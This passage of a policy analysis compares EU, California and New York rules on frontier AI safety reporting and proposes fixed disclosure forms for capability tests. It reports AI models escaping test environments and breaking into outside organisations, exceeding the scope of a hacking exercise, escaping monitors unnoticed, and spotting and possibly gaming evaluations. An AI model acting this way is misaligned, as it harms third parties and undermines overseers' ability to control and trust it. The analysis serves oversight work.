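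In California the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results when it releases the model. The statute doesn't define "summary", so the company could publish both scores or say only that it tested the model's hacking abilities and found the remaining risk acceptable. Publishing the 34 and omitting the 43 would be legally riskier, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. If the company withholds a score to protect cybersecurity, it must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

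The company doesn't have to send California the test records. But if its own engineers use the model, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company proposes.

New York will treat the result much as California does, though its new office could later ask for more by regulation.

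| Question about the test result | EU | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company record it? | Yes, with methods and samples | Yes, in effect, since it must summarise the result | As in California |
| Must it send the result to officials? | Yes, in full, by the time of release | Only a summary of risks from internal use | As in California, unless rules add more |
| Must it publish the result? | A summary, if necessary for dealing with the risk | A summary of the assessment and its results | As in California |
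| Does the law require the score itself? | Yes, in the report to the AI Office | Not expressly | Not expressly |

The EU gives officials nearly all the information and the public little of it, while the American states rely on the public to read summaries that may contain no numbers. The EU's choice makes sense for hacking ability, because detailed results could help attackers choose a model. But the EU's approach works only if the AI Office has enough skilled people to read the reports. The experts who chaired the drafting called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI. Few outsiders can tell whether officials have examined a report closely.

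### From "clear responsibilities" to a checklist

Some of the code's phrases are as vague as the law's. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify who inside a company should do it. Commitment 8 of the code requires companies to define "clear responsibilities" for these risks across all levels of the organisation and describe them in the framework. It then names four responsibilities and treats the duty as fulfilled if the company assigns them in a particular way.

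| Responsibility | Who holds it under the code's safe option | What an official could check |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | Does the committee exist, and do its written duties include systemic risk? |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Which executive answers for which risk? |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products | Does this person also have a release to deliver? |
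| Assurance | For example, a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Who reports to the board on whether the process works? |

The EU's publications office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* in October 2026. The study focuses on these four responsibilities because it finds that they most need clarification. It interprets the commitment as a lawyer would a statute, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. It also applies the EU principles of proportionality and effectiveness, and compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for the whole commitment and a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities.

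The code would bar a large company's chief executive from the monitoring role, because it excludes anyone responsible for the core business activities that create the risk, and a chief executive is responsible for all of them. The surrounding text supports this reading, since it gives ownership and monitoring to different executives. So does the purpose, because the monitor should have no stake in the release date. A small company only needs one person on its executive board with the task of monitoring, and proportionality would probably allow that person to have other jobs. The phrase "clear responsibilities" can therefore be checked by asking whether a large company's monitor is also responsible for the activities that create the risk, and whether a small company has given someone on its board the task of monitoring.

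A study is not binding, but a checklist published by the Commission may have as much practical influence as formal guidance. The checklist has the same weakness as LabMD's security rules, because a company can appoint a risk officer, name the officer in the framework and ignore what the officer recommends. The code's further duty to promote a "healthy risk culture" is meant to address this. Its examples of evidence include anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns, and internal reports that managers act on. These are harder to turn into a checklist, though a regulator could at least ask to see the surveys.

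### How many days is "undue delay"?

The Act's phrase "without undue delay" gave way more easily to numbers. The code sets a deadline that runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to the outside,
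- ten days for a death, and
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company has done. A root-cause analysis can come later, but the company must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to the code, evidence disappears quickly, so companies need to start keeping records before anything goes wrong.

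SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York will give it 72 hours. How each law defines an incident matters more than the deadline. In California, stolen or altered model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Harm on the catastrophic scale described above also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

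Two incidents disclosed in July 2026 show how these definitions could create different reporting duties. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Later that month, Anthropic reported that models it was testing had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Nobody reported deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so a company could plausibly conclude that SB 53 required no report unless the model had deceived its developer. The EU code requires companies to report a model's cyberattack within five days if it is a serious breach.

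OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. It did not notify the EU of an earlier episode in May, when its models left their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. The Commission did not yet have the power to impose fines at the time.

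### The first requests

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal questions, in documents titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says the requests were not simple, despite their title. He describes supervision in the preceding year as very cooperative, and concludes that the office now expects companies to have worked out whether they are covered, prepared their documents, and either signed the code or found another way to comply.

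Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the questions on safety covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she told the Act's panel of scientific advisers in October that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

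More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright, mainly because they had published no training-data summary or hadn't answered informal enquiries. Some providers received no request because the office was already in close contact with them. Companies must reply to a request. If one doesn't, the Commission can send another, and may fine the company if it doesn't answer that either. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, The Star, 2026) describes the requests as preliminary to any formal investigation.

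The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic then led to more specific questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents and that the AI Office had found them insufficient. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), points out that the report describes requests and contains no finding that either company broke the law. Even so, the judgement matters for the meaning of the Act's broad words, because the AI Office has in effect told two companies that a particular set of documents doesn't describe an incident in enough detail. Other providers would learn a good deal from those documents and the office's objections, but the AI Office hasn't published either.

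By late November the Commission had asked both companies for further details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the questions covered the number of incidents, where in the EU they had effects, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safeguards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The code also covers this subject, giving less legible reasoning as an example of a change that a model report should mention.

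In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

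Several groups want the Commission to do more than read what companies send. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. In the hacking example, that would mean rerunning the 50 tasks on the same model. The code already requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is about as safe as one that has already passed this process. But companies select these evaluators under their own published criteria, so the evaluations aren't equivalent to a regulator's inspection.

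### Models that nobody has released

Any EU case against the two companies faces a basic objection because the incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to argue that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

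The Act's definitions support him. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the requests, explains three of them. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, a company that never releases a model has no duties for it, however dangerous it is.

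An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews an answer that only partly meets the objection. The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why regulators should care, but it doesn't supply the wording missing from the Act. Oddly, if the Act begins to apply only when a model escapes, it didn't require the company to build stronger containment beforehand.

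The Commission's official position, as it told Soares, is that the duties for an advanced model begin earlier and apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The code also requires signatories to take into account the models they are developing and using, as well as those they sell, and to run lighter tests at set points during development. This approach fits the Act fairly well for a model that the company later releases, because the provider must then account for how it built the model. It fits less well for a model that the company keeps internal, and neither a voluntary code nor a statement to a journalist can extend the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign the code, so the Commission can fairly ask whether they kept to it.

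The Act itself offers two more routes to covering models used only internally, and both are uncertain. First, its exclusion for research doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as something a provider does on purpose, to gather data outside a laboratory, so an agent's unplanned break-in at a real company may not count. Second, Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that some internal uses are covered. For example, a model that writes the code for next year's commercial model might count as essential to a product. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't apply to what they keep in-house. The question matters in practice because,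 according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

California's later law, SB 53, avoids this problem by defining a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, whether or not the model is released. A company's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight, and must explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models. The duty to publish a report on a particular model still depends on deployment, which means making the model available to others. SB 53 clearly covers a model kept inside the company, but it would probably not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident. EU law clearly requires companies to report such incidents, though it may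 not cover the model.

The Court of Justice will probably have to settle the EU's side of the dispute, perhaps in an appeal against a fine. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation and that applying its powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. He also mentioned the EU's product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. This raises the question of whether a company whose AI escapes need only show that it didn't want this to happen. A regulator would want to know what the company had done to prevent the escape, which a safety framework and test records are meant to show.

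### Enforcement in the United States

California appears not to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. In the best-known accusation, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and the group argued that the company's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said that the framework's wording had been ambiguous, and that it interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods.

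OpenAI's defence depends on the wording of a rule that it drafted itself. The dispute is over whether one condition or two triggered the safeguards. A court might hold ambiguous wording against its author, as judges sometimes do with contracts, but might also be reluctant to fine a company for breaking a promise that can reasonably be read another way. The Attorney General could settle the point for other developers by publishing his view of how frameworks should describe their triggers.

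The escapes of summer 2026 led to legal action under older laws. A non-profit sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI calls the case meritless. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. If the FTC proceeds as it did on data security, companies may again learn from settlements what records they must keep.

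Several bills in Congress would delegate the details, nearly all of them to the Department of Commerce. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill, introduced by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner on 24 September, that would set up a permanent AI Safety Board there and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, a four-day violation could cost as much as California's maximum penalty. Transformer's survey of three other proposals in early December found that each would also create a regulator in the department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the regulator would decide what evidence is enough for each model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion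 draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could look at test records without waiting for a summary. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to write its framework to satisfy California, New York, the EU and the federal government at once.

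## Which safety information can be put into a fixed form

California and New York largely leave developers to decide how to describe a test of a dangerous capability, and even the EU code lists subjects rather than fields. Some researchers would prefer a fixed form, and the case for one runs like this:

1. Readers need facts that they can compare across models and companies.
2. Free text drifts into boilerplate, so it doesn't give them such facts.
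3. A form makes omissions visible.
4. Safety disclosures should therefore have a form.

The argument looks strong for food labels and the EU's training-data template, but each of its premises needs some qualification for AI safety. It also depends on the unstated premise that somebody will use the completed forms.

### Comparable facts

The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, consists of questions about fixing problems in laboratory work with viruses. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on it, the same as the older o1, using a version in which each question has one right answer. On the version SecureBio recommends, in which a model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the 59% scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work. *What do model reports say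 about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version may have been too easy to show a difference between the two models.

The paper also examines Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. The paper added published scores from human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This tells a reader much more about risk than a comparison with other Google models. The comparison with experts is slightly off, as the paper acknowledges, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test and the model took the easier one.

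So the first premise holds, but scores are comparable only if they come from the same test and the reader knows the conditions of each run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that collects scattered results into a common record, and its monitoring tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Even with no duplicates, those results would cover less than 3% of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Leading models share more tests than that average suggests, but a form can standardise how companies report tests without making them run the same ones.

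### Uneven reports and visible gaps

Companies' annual reports to investors became longer and less specific, but reports on AI safety tests seem to have a different problem. The best evidence comes from STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drafted its 28 criteria, which fall into six groups, with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025).

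| Group | Example of what a report must state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which scores would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, and who wrote the answer key |
| Elicitation | Which version the testers used, and which safeguards were on |
| Performance | The average or best score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
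| Baseline | How well human experts did, and how their test differed |
| Interpretation | What result would prove the conclusion wrong |

A report earns 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for meeting a stated minimum and 0 otherwise. The facts must be in the report, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in someone else's paper.

Reed and colleagues applied these criteria to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. They counted 23 criteria, since some of the 28 are alternatives to each other. Eight were fully met by at least one report, eight more were at best partly met, and seven were not met at all.

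The reports differed widely. On its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Boilerplate would look much the same in every report, so the second premise is weak for test results, at least in 2025. Companies could still settle on stock phrases as more laws require these reports.

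The third premise holds up best. None of the three reports gave a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's best performance, or a concrete result that would have changed the company's conclusion. Few readers would notice such gaps without a checklist, especially as the reports are getting long. The one for GPT-6 Astra is 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a 2026 website for comparing 28 of these reports.

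But a checklist reveals only the omissions it has an item for. STREAM has no criterion for tests that a company ran but did not report. A developer that ran twelve tests and reported only the eight most reassuring could earn full marks on all eight. A field for the total number of tests would help if somebody could check that number.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers far more, scoring 13 developers on 100 indicators that range from data and computing power to a model's effects after release. The researchers invited companies to report on themselves. For six that did not, they gathered the information by hand, with some help from AI agents.

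| Group | Developers | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, and without it that year's average would have been 36. The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in method, because the 2025 index used many rewritten indicators and included companies that had never taken part. It also partly reflects reduced disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

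The index's safety findings match those of the STREAM comparison. Developers publish many test results but say little about their methods, and none adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested, so this gap affects every other number in a report.

### Who would use the form

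The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made a broad case against disclosure laws in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). Such a law works only if legislators choose the right facts, firms explain them clearly, and readers notice, understand and apply them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that at least one of these steps regularly fails. People receive so many loan terms, consent forms and privacy notices that ignoring most of them is sensible, and plainer wording helps little because the decisions themselves are complicated.

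Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had reached a more hopeful view in *Full Disclosure* (2007), which compared disclosure policies that worked with ones that failed. In their account, disclosure works when it becomes part of the routines of both readers and firms. Readers must get the information when they are making a choice and act on it, and firms must notice the change in readers' behavior and respond. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window fits this account, since a diner sees it while deciding whether to go in.

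The two books agree more than their conclusions suggest, because both predict that a long technical document will fail if it reaches ordinary people at the wrong moment. Trans fat labels fit the second book well, since producers responded by changing their recipes.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection seems decisive against an AI safety form for consumers. Hardly anyone can use a virology score to choose a chatbot, and a pandemic would also kill many people who never used one. The objection is weaker if the readers are officials, independent evaluators, insurers, corporate customers and specialist journalists. These readers are few, read such documents for a living, and can compare each new model's entry with the last. *Evaluation Cards* makes a similar distinction by showing the same record differently to researchers and to other readers.

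The other half of the cycle is less secure because it depends on companies expecting consequences. Five of the largest developers in the transparency index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. This is a guess about motives, but if it is right, voluntary scoring would improve the worst developers without changing the rest.

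### Sorting the facts

The food label depended on an agreed unit, a test that gives nearly the same answer whoever runs it, and someone who can check the result without trusting the producer. The same conditions separate fairly clearly the safety facts that can be put into a fixed form from those that can't. The placements in this table are judgements based on the cases discussed below it, and no study has tested them.

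| Safety fact | Unit | Repeatable test | Checker outside the company | Suits a field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of an incident | Day | Yes, from logs | Victims and authorities | Yes |
| Evaluation conditions | Yes or no, and counts | Yes, from logs | Whoever ran or commissioned the test | Yes |
| Outside access | Level of access, days | Yes | The outside evaluators | Yes |
| Change to a safeguard | Date and version | Yes, for the change; harder for its effect | Officials with access to records | Mostly |
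| Dangerous-capability result | Share of one test's tasks | Only with the same model, tools and effort | Evaluators with access to the model | Only with its conditions |
| "The risk is acceptable" | None | None | None | No |

Many facts about an incident during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, would fit a fixed form. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real organisations. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the safeguards that protect the public versions were off. AISI published its report on 4 August 2026. Each of these facts would take one line, and both AISI and Anthropic can confirm them. The underlying rate is less certain. Nine in 43 is 21%, but with so few runs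 the 95% interval is about 11% to 35%.

Even a simple count of incidents depends on how the company searched for them. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find the three break-ins that it disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and used a model to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. It found nothing else "of similar or worse severity", so the count also depends on a judgement about severity. An incident field would need a second line for how many records the company searched and how.

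Outside access looks hard to standardise, since the EU code requires only "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, show how a form could replace the adjective. They separate access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, and define three levels:

- AL1: evaluators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and they receive minimal information.
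- AL2: evaluators have partial access to the model's internals and substantial information.
- AL3: evaluators have full access to the internals and comprehensive information.

"AL2, 15 working days" would tell a reader far more than "appropriate access", although "substantial" is still a broad word. The evaluators would also know immediately if the entry were false.

A company can state that it replaced a safeguard, such as a filter, on a certain date, much as a vendor lists software updates. Someone has to attack the new filter to find out whether it is weaker, so that is again a capability question.

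A form can't hold a correct value for the claim that a risk is "acceptable", because the claim combines an estimate of probability and harm with a view of how much danger other people should bear in return for the benefits. A form can record facts about the claim, such as the threshold, the date the company set it and who approved it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 25% for outside validation of its risk models, because only the company's own advisory group approves them. A reader who knows this can give the company's conclusion less weight.

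### One entry, worked through

A form could present the hacking test from the earlier example like this, with some more invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Release version, and the same model without refusal training, each with a date |
| Tools allowed | Command line and common hacking tools in a simulated network, no internet |
| Attempts | Ten per task; one success counts as solved |
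| Score, release version | 34 of 50, or 68% (95% interval 54% to 79%) |
| Score without refusal training | 43 of 50, or 86% (95% interval 74% to 93%) |
| Human baseline | Six security professionals, one attempt of up to an hour per task; average 29 of 50 |
| Who ran it | The developer; an outside evaluator repeated 20 tasks |
| Threshold | 40 of 50, set before testing |

The attempts line matters because a company could raise or lower its score by changing the number of attempts, without changing the model. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time it tries, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The number of attempts also affects the human comparison, because the professionals had one attempt each. If the unrestricted model solved only 27 tasks on its first try, it would trail the professionals when given one attempt but beat them when given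 ten. Both comparisons are valid, since an attacker may well have ten attempts, but a reader needs to know which one is being reported.

The interval for the unrestricted version runs from 74% to 93%, and the threshold is 80%. The model passed the threshold on these 50 tasks, but the test is too small to show that it would do so on another 50 like them. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 185 tasks. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the developer's testers were less skilled than a determined attacker. If an expert team could get the model through 47 tasks, the entry would be accurate but still understate the danger.

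McCaslin and colleagues give a model answer for each criterion, and some are more exact than this entry. Their sample version field includes a timestamp down to the second and whether the tested version is identical to the public one. Their sample threshold includes the name of the outside party with whom the imaginary developer registered it before testing. Under that threshold, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a higher score only means the developer must test further.

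### When a model suspects a test

In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

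The model may consider the possibility without acting on it, so the 96% doesn't show that it behaved better than it otherwise would have. It does make a good result harder to interpret. Suppose testers run a scenario 1,000 times and the model never misbehaves. If suspicion makes no difference, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If suspicion might make the model behave, only the other 40 runs are informative, and at the same confidence level the true rate could be as high as about 7%, even though the reported score would still be "0 of 1,000".

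The problem affects some entries more than others. A model that solves 43 tasks in the hacking test can do them, whatever it believed at the time. A low score is weaker evidence, because a model might hold back. Scores for behaviour are affected most. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research when placed as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. It also measured how well the models could tell the simulation from real use. Without the second measurement, a reader could not know how far to trust a result that showed no sabotage.

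The EU code partly addresses this. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, lists the code's requirements for rigorous evaluations and for methods that reduce the risk of a model underperforming on purpose. It also names evaluation awareness as a challenge.

A form could include a line for evaluation awareness, but there is no agreed unit for it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, says Anthropic reported a figure of 43% for the same model. That is the share of audit transcripts in which a reviewer linked the model's internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice it made, whereas AISI's 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated. A field headed "evaluation awareness, %" would accept either figure. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the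 direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour, which is what a reader would most need to correct the score.

The choice of denominator causes a similar problem. In the weakest of AISI's simulated test environments, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. But it refused to try in 64% of its runs across all environments. If it refused equally often in the weakest one, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. A company that wanted to reassure readers could report the 16% figure from the same results that a critic could report as 45%.

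### Forms in a young science

One objection to a fixed form is that it would freeze methods that are still changing. STREAM is already dated, because it covers question-and-answer benchmarks, while the incidents of 2026 involved agents that broke into real systems. McCaslin and colleagues present STREAM as a first version and expect to revise it. They also limit it to how well a company describes a test, not which tests it runs. A developer can therefore satisfy every criterion with a badly flawed test, as long as readers can see the flaws. The planned revisions and limited scope answer much of the objection, though no second version seems to have appeared in the sixteen months since publication.

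Revising a fixed form can make results harder to compare over time. Researchers updated the transparency index's indicators to keep up with the industry, which made it harder to tell how much of the fall from 58 to 41 was real. The best compromise is probably to fix the lines that any test will have, such as version, tools, attempts and tester, and let the list of tests change. Definitions may also last longer if they are relative to current technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, counts a model as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so nobody has to amend a number as the technology advances. American officials are also working on methods, and ExecutiveGov reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has released a first public draft on automated benchmark tests of language models.

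A second worry is that firms will tailor their products to look good on the form. Bakers could do this with the trans fat line, and McCaslin and colleagues cite findings that AI companies tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues tried to make STREAM harder to game by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For example, a report must state the expertise of the people who wrote the test, which is harder to pad than an answer about how the company developed it. The researchers also had five people score two reports using a late draft of STREAM, checked whether the scores agreed, and then clarified the wording.

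These measures help against lazy answers but not against deliberately misleading ones. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so a developer could fill in every field honestly and still publish a misleading score. Outside evaluators who can choose their own tests offer better protection, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for them to verify companies' claims with deep access to non-public information.

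The remaining danger is telling attackers too much. A sample question about modifying a virus could be hazardous, and a list of successful hacking techniques would help criminals. STREAM allows a developer to redact such details if enough remains to show how hard the question is. Its example removes the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keeps the number of steps, their approximate length and the question's rank in difficulty. If facts are too sensitive to print at all, the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen them. The developer then loses no marks for leaving them out.

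Attestation works for the first five fields of the sample entry, which rarely contain anything dangerous, and it is most needed for the full records of each attempt. Its weakness is that readers have to trust a body that may have had a week of chat access or three months with the model's weights. The attestation could also state Charnock and colleagues' access level and the number of days, so that readers would give less weight to "AL1, five days" than to "AL3, sixty days".
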